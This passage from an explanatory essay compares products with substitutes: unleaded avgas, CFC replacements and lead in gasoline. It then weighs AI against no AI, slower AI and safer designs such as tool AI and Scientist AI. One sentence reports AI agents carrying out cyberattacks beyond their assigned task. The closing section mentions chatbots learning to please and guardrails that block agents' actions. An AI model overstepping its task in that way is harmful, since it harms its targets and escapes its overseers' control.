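The federal test is looser than the California court's. Airports that have taken federal money and sold 100LL in 2022 generally have to keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until they offer an approved unleaded replacement. The replacement has to work in "nearly all" piston aircraft and meet an industry standard or another standard the FAA accepts. A fuel that didn't work in 3 percent of the fleet might pass this test, but it would fail the court's if those aircraft included an entire type, such as helicopters.

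In March 2025, the FAA ruled that Santa Clara County had acted unlawfully by stopping leaded fuel sales at its two airports. Gipson (2025), in *The Rush to Discontinue the Use of Leaded Aviation Fuel*, read this decision and the California ruling as supporting the use of leaded fuel until a "drop-in" replacement is ready. Strictly defined, a drop-in fuel would meet the existing specification for 100LL. The FAA has since concluded that no such fuel is feasible, partly because an unleaded fuel cannot meet a specification written for a leaded one, so a requirement for a drop-in fuel in this sense could never be met.

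By the summer of 2026, GAMI's fuel, G100UL, was on sale at only four airports, although more than a million gallons had been produced. The FAA was still reviewing it for helicopters. Nobody had established what caused the reported damage to sealants, and how workers prepared the tank surfaces could also have contributed. GAMI recommends replacing some rubber parts with other materials. The FAA plans to test G100UL and two rival fuels under the same conditions as 100LL, and expects results by spring 2027. This comparison is necessary because a leak in an aircraft using G100UL is weak evidence against the fuel unless similar aircraft leak less often on 100LL.

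The rivals have made progress on the problems the court identified. Swift Fuels obtained an ASTM production standard for its fuel, 100R, in 2025. AVweb's *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe* reports that the fuel's approvals cover about 70 percent of FAA-approved aircraft types and that a distributor in Europe sells it for slightly less than 100LL. A third fuel, UL100, has a standard for testing only. But none of the three producers currently supports mixing its fuel with another's, so a pilot who fills up with one could land at an airport that sells only another.

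Airports have to make their own judgment about availability. The National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) advises them to ask which fuels suppliers can deliver, in what volumes and at what price, and says that an airport may rule out any fuel without an ASTM standard at the start. It suggests three ways to estimate demand, which give different values of q, the share of users who would switch:

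- count every aircraft that the fuel's approval covers;
- count only those whose owners say they are interested; or
- count only those whose owners already have the certificate they need.

The last estimate could be zero. It is likely too low for a new fuel, because few owners will pay for permission to use a fuel that no nearby airport sells.

Approval and supply do not guarantee sales either. UL94, an older unleaded fuel, can legally power more than 70 percent of American piston aircraft, although its octane is too low for high-performance engines. AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* reports that one airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years and about 24 gallons of UL94. Price may be one reason. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that in July 2024, at airports that sold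 both, UL94 cost 68 cents more per gallon on average than leaded 100LL. Ryan's *Avgas Prices Rise for Fourth Straight Month* (2026) reports that 100LL reached a six-month high in October 2026, so that gap may have changed.

Environmental groups told the FAA in Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) that approved alternatives already exist for nearly all piston aircraft. In its plan, the FAA expects buyers to choose among the fuels, but also says that federal regulation will be necessary to end the use of leaded 100LL. The target date is the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. In July 2026, FAA deputy administrator Chris Rocheleau called that date "aggressive" and said safety would come first, according to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*.

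### CFCs and substitutes that nobody yet made

A substitute may be unavailable only because nobody has a reason to make it. Substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-known example. CFCs were once a safer alternative themselves. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that CFCs cooled just as well and were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

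In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The next year, DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health by destroying ozone. It looked for replacements in the late 1970s but set the work aside in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation or the market gave it a reason to produce them.

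In the early 1980s, DuPont could truthfully say that many uses of CFCs had no substitute on the market. But chemists already knew of promising molecules, including HFC-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) that contains no chlorine and does not destroy ozone. The main obstacles were toxicity testing, the need to build factories, and customers' unwillingness to pay more while CFCs were legal and cheap. Under the California court's definition, the lack of demand would have made the substitutes unavailable.

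Regulation created that demand. In 1987, governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the late 1990s, and they later agreed to phase it out completely in rich countries by 1996. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, which narrowed the price gap. Chemical companies shared the cost of toxicity tests, and factories were producing HFC-134a commercially by 1991. DuPont had predicted this timing correctly about five years earlier.

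Other industries moved faster because they did not need a new refrigerant. Makers of spray cans turned to pumps and cheap hydrocarbon gases. Some electronics companies changed how they soldered circuit boards so that the boards no longer needed cleaning, an option that a search for a chemical that copied CFCs would have missed. Hodges (1997) reported in *Falling Prices* that industry adopted some substitutes in as little as two years, when people had expected them to take eight or nine.

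Forecasts of the cost were also too high. Hodges gave these figures:

| Cost of replacing CFCs | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Per kilogram of CFCs | $3.55 to cut use by half (1988) | $2.45 to end production entirely (1993) |
| Per new car, for air conditioning | $650 to $1,200 (1993) | $40 to $400 (1997) |

Both per-kilogram figures are forecasts, so they show that regulators lowered their expectations, but not what companies spent. The figures for cars are better evidence. Even the lowest forecast was about 1.6 times the highest later estimate.

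CFCs may be an unusually favorable case. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen environmental and workplace rules. Regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, partly because the rules reduced pollution or injuries less than expected. They overestimated and underestimated the cost per unit of reduction about equally often, except under rules that used economic incentives, where their estimates were consistently too high. A forecast from a maker or a regulator is therefore weak evidence that a substitute costs too much, but the true cost may not be lower than forecast.

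A deadline also doesn't guarantee that chemists will find a substitute. Governments had to exempt asthma inhalers from the CFC phase-out for years while companies developed CFC-free ones. An industry research group had evaluated 279 experimental fuels before the FAA gave up on a drop-in aviation fuel.

### HFCs and the climate

HFCs solved the ozone problem but warm the climate. The table compares three refrigerants by how much a kilogram of each warms the planet over 100 years, on a scale where carbon dioxide is 1. The first two warming figures come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment.

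| Refrigerant | Destroys ozone | Warming per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Yes | 10,900 |
| HFC-134a | No | 1,430 |
| Isobutane | No | Less than 5 |

A kilogram of HFC-134a released into the air causes 87 percent less warming than a kilogram of CFC-12, which it replaced, and avoids the damage to ozone. Compared with releasing nothing, it adds as much warming as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

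In 1993, an eastern German company working with Greenpeace began selling refrigerators that used isobutane. Isobutane is flammable, but a household refrigerator needs only a small amount. For these refrigerators, HFC-134a was safer than CFC-12 but not the best substitute. Isobutane was harder to use in car air conditioners, which need more refrigerant and can leak in a crash. Carmakers later adopted HFO-1234yf, which causes very little warming. It breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water and whose long-term effects scientists are still studying.

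In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of HFCs, an imperfect substitute for CFCs, by more than 80 percent over about thirty years. Adopting the substitute quickly had not prevented them from replacing it later.

### The replacements for lead in gasoline

Unlike with CFCs, engineers knew of other antiknock agents before leaded gasoline went on sale. But as refiners removed lead from the 1970s onward, they made up part of the lost octane with *aromatics*, which are ring-shaped molecules. These include toluene, xylene and benzene, and benzene can cause leukemia.

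This was a poor reason to keep lead, because regulators could address the problem by limiting benzene itself. From 1995, they limited it to 1 percent of the gasoline sold in the American cities with the worst smog, and they later extended limits to the whole country. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which destroy much of the benzene and other pollution in a car's exhaust, so cars with converters needed unleaded gasoline.

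MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) caused a less expected problem by contaminating drinking water. Refiners began adding it to gasoline in 1979 to raise octane. They used much more of it in the 1990s, after Congress required cleaner-burning gasoline with added oxygen, so the removal of lead accounts for only part of its use. MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so when underground tanks leaked, it traveled farther through the soil than most of gasoline's other ingredients. People could taste it in water at very low concentrations. In 1996, MTBE contamination forced Santa Monica, California, to close wells that supplied about half of its drinking water.

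Several states banned MTBE, and by 2006 most American refiners had switched to ethanol, which had already been an alternative to lead in the 1920s. So MTBE was worse than another available substitute, at least where tanks leaked, but this does not show that it was worse than lead. The average blood lead level of American children aged one to five fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in the late 1970s to less than 4 around 1990. Removing lead from gasoline was a major cause, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans over that period. Scientists have found no comparable nationwide harm to children from MTBE.

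"Regrettable substitution" can mean that the replacement is worse than the original product, which would be a reason to have kept the original. It can also mean only that the replacement is worse than another available replacement, which is a reason to have chosen more carefully and may also be a reason to switch now.

### Risk against risk

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the best-known account of such problems in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They called the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the *target risk*, and any danger that the policy creates or increases a *countervailing risk*. They sorted countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

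| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A patient who switches from naproxen to Vioxx trades a risk of ulcers for a risk of heart attacks, which is a risk substitution. MTBE was partly a risk transformation, because it reduced air pollution for people near busy roads but contaminated the water of people near leaking tanks. The distinction matters because a patient can choose between her own risks, whereas a family with a contaminated well never agreed to the trade.

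Graham and Wiener wanted decision-makers to weigh both risks by their likelihood, their severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. They also recommended looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both risks. Isobutane refrigerators come close, but they carry a small risk of fire.

Defenders of a product sometimes point to a hazard in the substitute and conclude that people should keep using the original. This shows only that the substitute's harm, H_a, is greater than zero. To show that switching would increase harm, they need evidence that H_a is greater than H_p, the harm of the original product.

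A safer substitute can still fail the full test, because benefits count too. Suppose the alternative in the invented example turns out to do 25 units of harm instead of 5. That is still less than the product's 30, but the alternative's net value falls from 87 to 67, below the product's 70.

Often nobody knows whether such a hidden harm exists. If it would be 50 units, people should still switch as long as its probability is below 34 percent, because the alternative is otherwise better by 17 units and 17/50 is 0.34. This assumes that they care only about the average result and can't switch back. If they can stop using the substitute when they discover the harm, they can accept a higher probability. A close chemical relative of the original deserves more suspicion, since it may cause harm in the same way.

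Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts who look for a regulation's harmful side effects often ignore its helpful ones. Removing lead from gasoline made catalytic converters possible, and phasing out CFCs slowed global warming as well as protecting the ozone layer. An analyst who counts the harms of benzene and HFCs against these policies also has to count those benefits in their favor.

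The new aviation fuels raise the same question. Swift's 100R contains ETBE, an ether closely related to MTBE, and UL100 also contains ethers. Leaks near wells are therefore an obvious danger to investigate, and the FAA plans to assess the fuels' toxicology and exhaust emissions. Any harm researchers find has to be weighed against the lead that 100LL now puts into the air around airports.

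## AI compared with no AI and with slower AI

Leaded gasoline and Vioxx were already on sale when people argued about substitutes for them. The most powerful AI systems now in dispute don't exist yet, so people have to forecast the benefits of both those systems and their alternatives. The simplest alternative is "no AI", which in this debate usually means keeping today's systems but never building *superintelligence*, AI that would far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task.

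### The case that going without AI is not safe

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, many people now dying have diseases that AI could soon make curable, and they would die without advanced AI.

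The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no medical reason.

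His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that people die mostly from accidents and similar causes, and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

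(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The result also depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Economists often discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life with a constant yearly death rate m is worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. That is about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 with it, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

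In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. One reader of the forum version objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another said the model leaves out what people want besides long and healthy lives, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not claim this way of counting is correct, only that it may be part of a more complete view. He had shown in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

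The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would refuse. People also have different amounts to lose, and Bostrom observes that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. But in *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and calls the case for speeding up abhorrent.

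Even if launching AI now is better than never launching it, launching later may be better still. Bostrom compares this to a heart patient who can sometimes wait for a more skillful surgeon, and most of his paper is about how long to wait before launching.

### How a comparison with no AI can overcount

A comparison with no AI can also exaggerate the benefit, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheaper.

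Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week. Without AI, a memo takes her one hour and a data analysis takes four. She spends half her time on each and produces 20 memos and 5 analyses. AI then cuts the time for an analysis to one hour. She still divides her time equally and now produces 20 of each. There are three ways to measure how much AI has helped her.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
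| Time saved on her old tasks | 40 hours of work now takes 25 | 60% |
| Value of what she produces | See below | 100% |
| Time saved on her new tasks | 100 hours of work now takes 40 | 150% |

The last measure is too high because she would not have spent 80 hours on 20 analyses without AI. She does most of them only because AI has made them faster, and the extra ones are worth less to her. The first measure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to tasks that AI does well. The true gain lies between these two measures if she chooses her tasks well and knows how much AI helps with each. The middle row assumes that the value of her work is the square root of the product of memos and analyses, and this value rises from 10 to 20.

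Economists have known of this problem since the 1920s from their work on price indexes. Fogel's social saving has the same flaw as the last measure in the table, because it also uses the new quantities.

The choice of tasks to study can also introduce the error. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used it for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent. But people bring a chatbot the requests it handles best. A translator may ask for help with a routine letter but not a poem, so a fivefold gain on the letter doesn't mean all her translation goes five times faster.

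A claim about a new discovery can overstate AI's benefit by ignoring people who were close to making the same discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported in September that Claude had made its discovery with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours and selected 20 promising leads, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One lead was a string of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to genes for a known type of enzyme and a mystery protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results.

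Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that he said his team had studied the enzyme system for four years but had not yet published. Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see records of that input. It had already claimed only the wider system as new and acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme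 system*.

The two sides disagree about whether Claude drew on the Copenhagen team's work. Even if it did not, the incremental benefit may be small. If the team would have published a year later, Claude brought the discovery forward by a year. Counting the full value of any future gene therapy as a benefit of AI would be like crediting a drug maker with relief that patients could have had from another drug.

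Mestre said the Copenhagen team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years, so the team is also an imperfect example of science without AI. AI did save time on the search. If it saves a few weeks or months on each of thousands of such searches, the total could be large, though laboratory work and clinical trials would still limit how soon patients benefited.

### What a delay costs

Few people who want to reduce the danger from AI have to choose between superintelligence now and never. They can also ask for it to be built later, which gives up less of its benefit than never building it.

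Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits at a steady rate for 50 years, ending on a fixed date, and that a benefit counts the same whenever it comes. A two-year delay would then lose 2 of the 50 years of benefits, or 4 percent of the total. Someone who measured the loss from the delay by comparing AI with no AI would count 100 percent of the benefits as lost.

The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger enough. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe without the delay and p₁ the probability with it. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe, b the yearly benefit of AI, and d the length of the delay in years. Launching at once has an expected loss of p₀L. Waiting has an expected loss of p₁L, plus the benefits that people give up, d × b. Waiting is therefore better if

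(p₀ − p₁) × L > d × b

If a catastrophe destroyed only the 50 years of benefits, L would be 50b, and a two-year delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points, such as from 20 percent to below 16. But a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have. If that is worth another 50b, L is 100b and the threshold falls to 2 points. The formula slightly overstates the loss from delay because it counts the lost benefits even in cases where AI would have ended in catastrophe and brought none.

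The 4 percent is an average over people who would lose very different amounts. Someone who lives through the delay loses two years of benefits out of 50, while someone who dies of cancer during it loses all the benefits she could have had from AI.

Counting deaths separately is therefore useful. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive.

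| Delay | Benefits lost, if they end on a fixed date | Deaths at the current rate | Share of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 62 million | 0.75% |
| 2 years | 4% | 124 million | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 20% | 620 million | 7.5% |

These are the deaths that a delay would cause if AI could eventually prevent nearly all deaths. The number is the same whether the cures arrive all at once or gradually, because if each cure comes two years late, each disease kills for two more years. If AI could prevent only half of these deaths, the delay would cause half as many.

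A catastrophe that killed everyone would also be a total loss, but for all 8 billion people instead of the 124 million who would die during a two-year delay. Counting only people now alive, the delay would on average save more lives than it loses if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

### How long Bostrom's model would wait

Bostrom's second model works out the best delay. It assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

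(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, m₀ is 1/40, and m₁ is 1/1,400. The table gives the model's risk threshold for launch, calculated from this formula, and the waiting times Bostrom reports for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
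| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research makes no progress, waiting is pointless, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even when the risk is 80 percent. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

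The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means 2.5 percent of people die each year, more than three times the actual 0.75 percent. Bostrom chose the rate to match an average of 40 years left to live, but most people die late in those 40 years. With the actual death rate and a 10 percent yearly fall in risk, the formula would favor launching once the risk fell to about 6 percent instead of 19. The gap between the two death rates would narrow during a long delay, as the people now alive grew older and died at a higher rate.

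Bostrom also studies the possibility that safety research will speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test it. In that case the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument for a late pause is therefore also an argument against slowing down now. In one version, where superintelligence would be ready in five years by default and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than the default, even with a pause.

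### Ord and Jones on faster progress

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that speeding up progress is good at all, even setting aside any danger from a particular technology. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he argues that its value depends on whether faster progress would also bring forward the end of humanity.

Suppose that life has a value of 1 this year, 2 next year and so on, up to 10 in the tenth year, when humanity ends. The total is 55. If people could skip ahead by one year, so that life is worth 2 this year, there are two possible results:

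- If something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, ends humanity in the tenth year anyway, people get the values from 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65.
- If progress itself leads to the end, the end also comes a year sooner. People get the values from 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54.

In the second case, people skip one year of life and gain nothing. The 4 percent loss from a two-year delay depends on a fixed end date, as in the first case. If a delay also moved the end date back, people would still get the full 50 years of benefits, only later, and the delay would mainly harm those who died waiting.

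One argument for faster progress is that benefits count for more when they come sooner. In a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, Ord replies that the case for progress would then rest on impatience and amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". This reply is strong when applied to future generations but weaker when applied to a patient who will die before the cure, because a later benefit would not help her. Ord recommends either learning how progress affects extinction or favoring some kinds of progress over others, and the second option is a question about safer designs.

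The economist Charles Jones modeled a different tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes the model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version, which looks only at life after the AI stops running, shows why. Suppose that AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should keep running it as long as a year's growth is worth more than a 1 percent risk to everyone's life. If u(c) is the value of a year of life at income c, and u′(c) is the value of a little more income, this is true while

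u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < 10

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Suppose it starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less.

| Value of extra income | Best time to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds the same value | 40 years | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 4.5 years | 4.4% |

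Both planners have the same facts about AI, but one accepts more than seven times as much risk. Bostrom reports that Jones's planner accepts much more total risk if AI also saves lives, because extra income loses more of its value for rich people than extra years of life do.

Bostrom and Jones therefore agree more than they first appear to. When the benefit of AI is mainly more money, the case for accepting a risk of extinction weakens quickly as people get richer. The case for speed depends mostly on the claim that AI will save lives. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder also found that risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, because waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers. Binder warned that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

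### Amodei's call for more time

Amodei called on the industry to slow down in the same September 2026 essay in which he described his father's death. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and because AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

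He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He did not ask companies to stop training models, so his baseline is a somewhat slower version of the present, in which existing models keep improving and people keep using them. This kind of delay does less harm than the table of deaths suggests, because it postpones only the benefits that need more powerful AI.

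By the earlier calculation, Amodei's claim requires a two-year delay to reduce a 10 percent risk of extinction to below about 8.5 percent in order to save more lives than are lost by waiting. Safety research would have to remove about 8 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is only 2 percent, the delay has to remove about three-quarters of it. If it is 50 percent, removing 3 percent of it is enough. People who disagree about slowing down may therefore agree about how much research can achieve and differ only on how dangerous AI is now.

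In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. As a first measure, he said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research to make future models more capable.

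Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay Amodei had asked for. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step", so it is unfair to treat it as his whole plan. But by his own account the benefit comes from a delay of a year or more, and the new commitment provides much less.

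Other critics think even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

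If Lifland is right, the risk may hardly fall in the first two years and fall sharply only later. A short delay could then be worse than either no delay or a long one, because people would die waiting for a launch that was hardly any safer. About 7.5 percent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is possible if the risk starts at 50 percent, but not if it starts at 5 percent. Bostrom's second model cannot represent a risk that falls slowly at first and sharply later, because it assumes that each year of research removes the same fraction of the risk.

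### Doubts that the time would buy safety

The best argument against slowing down is that the harm from delay is nearly certain while the gain in safety is speculative. If AI could save lives, people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Dario Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz wants more caution, but someone who wants less could make the same complaint, because if nobody can show that good work makes AI safe, there is no way to show that two more years of that work will.

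Bostrom and Amodei disagree about when safety research is most useful. Bostrom expects only moderate progress until researchers have the systems that matter most, since they can't test a design that nobody has built. If Bostrom is right, a delay now would use up time that would be more useful later. Amodei describes today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI safe or dangerous. If he is right, researchers already have more to study than they have time for. Research on today's models will help only if its lessons still hold for much more capable ones, which may be impossible to confirm in advance.

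A slowdown could also increase the danger. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen:

- A pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends.
- Developers meet formal requirements that do nothing about the real dangers.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and people never get the benefits.

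Bostrom adds that work could move to less careful developers. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has already rejected a slowdown. If a slowdown raises the risk, p₁ is higher than p₀, and a delay of any length fails the test. But Bostrom lists these possibilities without estimating how likely they are. They are a good reason to design a slowdown carefully, and Bostrom himself says that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

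He also suggests that, instead of choosing the length of a delay in advance, developers could test a finished system repeatedly, launch it if it keeps passing, and wait if it fails. In one version of his model, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the risk rises slightly from 15.4 percent to 16.9. Both results are improvements in the model, because developers wait longer for dangerous systems and spend less time on safe ones. Testing works only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a system that fails.

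## AI compared with safer designs and with rival developers' AI

Besides delaying advanced AI, developers can change what kind they build. Several researchers have proposed designs they expect to deliver much of the benefit with less danger. If one of these would work, a developer of riskier AI has to show that its own design is better. Developers often answer with a different baseline, arguing that a rival would build the riskier AI anyway if they held back.

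### Four safer designs

Some AI systems do only one scientific job. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make it up, and cannot do anything else, such as plan a cyberattack. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species to find positions that tend to change together, because such positions often touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known proteins uses these patterns to predict a three-dimensional shape, with a confidence score for each part. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

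In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting general ability from many limited systems. He preferred to think of advanced AI as a collection of services, and objected to the habit of imagining it as a single mind with goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. In drug development, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and another predict side effects, and each would stop when it finished its task.

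Drexler does not expect a collection of AI services to be weaker than a single general AI. His later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, includes AI research among the possible services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he called this the short path to superintelligence. He also described agents, systems that act on their own to pursue goals, as useful products of the collection. If he is right, people would give up little by choosing services, but they could also use those services to build the agents that critics fear.

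Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, describes "tool AI" in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human. He sorts systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are, and would forbid only those that are all three. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties would need more care. People would make the important decisions, and the maker of an autonomous system would have to state the probability that it exceeds its limits and justify that number. Engineers can already prove such properties mathematically, but only simple properties of short programs.

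The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that understands the world without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals to be dangerous. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and its ways to act would be strictly limited. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If asked whether a drug causes liver damage, it might answer "12 percent" and list its reasons.

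They propose that scientists could use it for research, including research on building smarter AI safely, and that companies could use it as a guardrail that checks an agent's planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares safety methods, calls the design an architectural bet because its safety depends on directing growing ability into explanation and prediction instead of action.

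Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from donors. It has no working product yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

### The safety argument for Scientist AI

LawZero's progress so far is mainly theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how they would train the part that makes predictions. A chatbot learns by imitating what people write and then by earning approval for its answers, so it may pick up human drives or learn to please. The predictor would instead treat most text as evidence that someone made a claim. For example, given that a blogger wrote that a bridge is unsafe, it would estimate the probability that the bridge is unsafe. Its training would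 never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, so it would have no incentive to learn to steer events.

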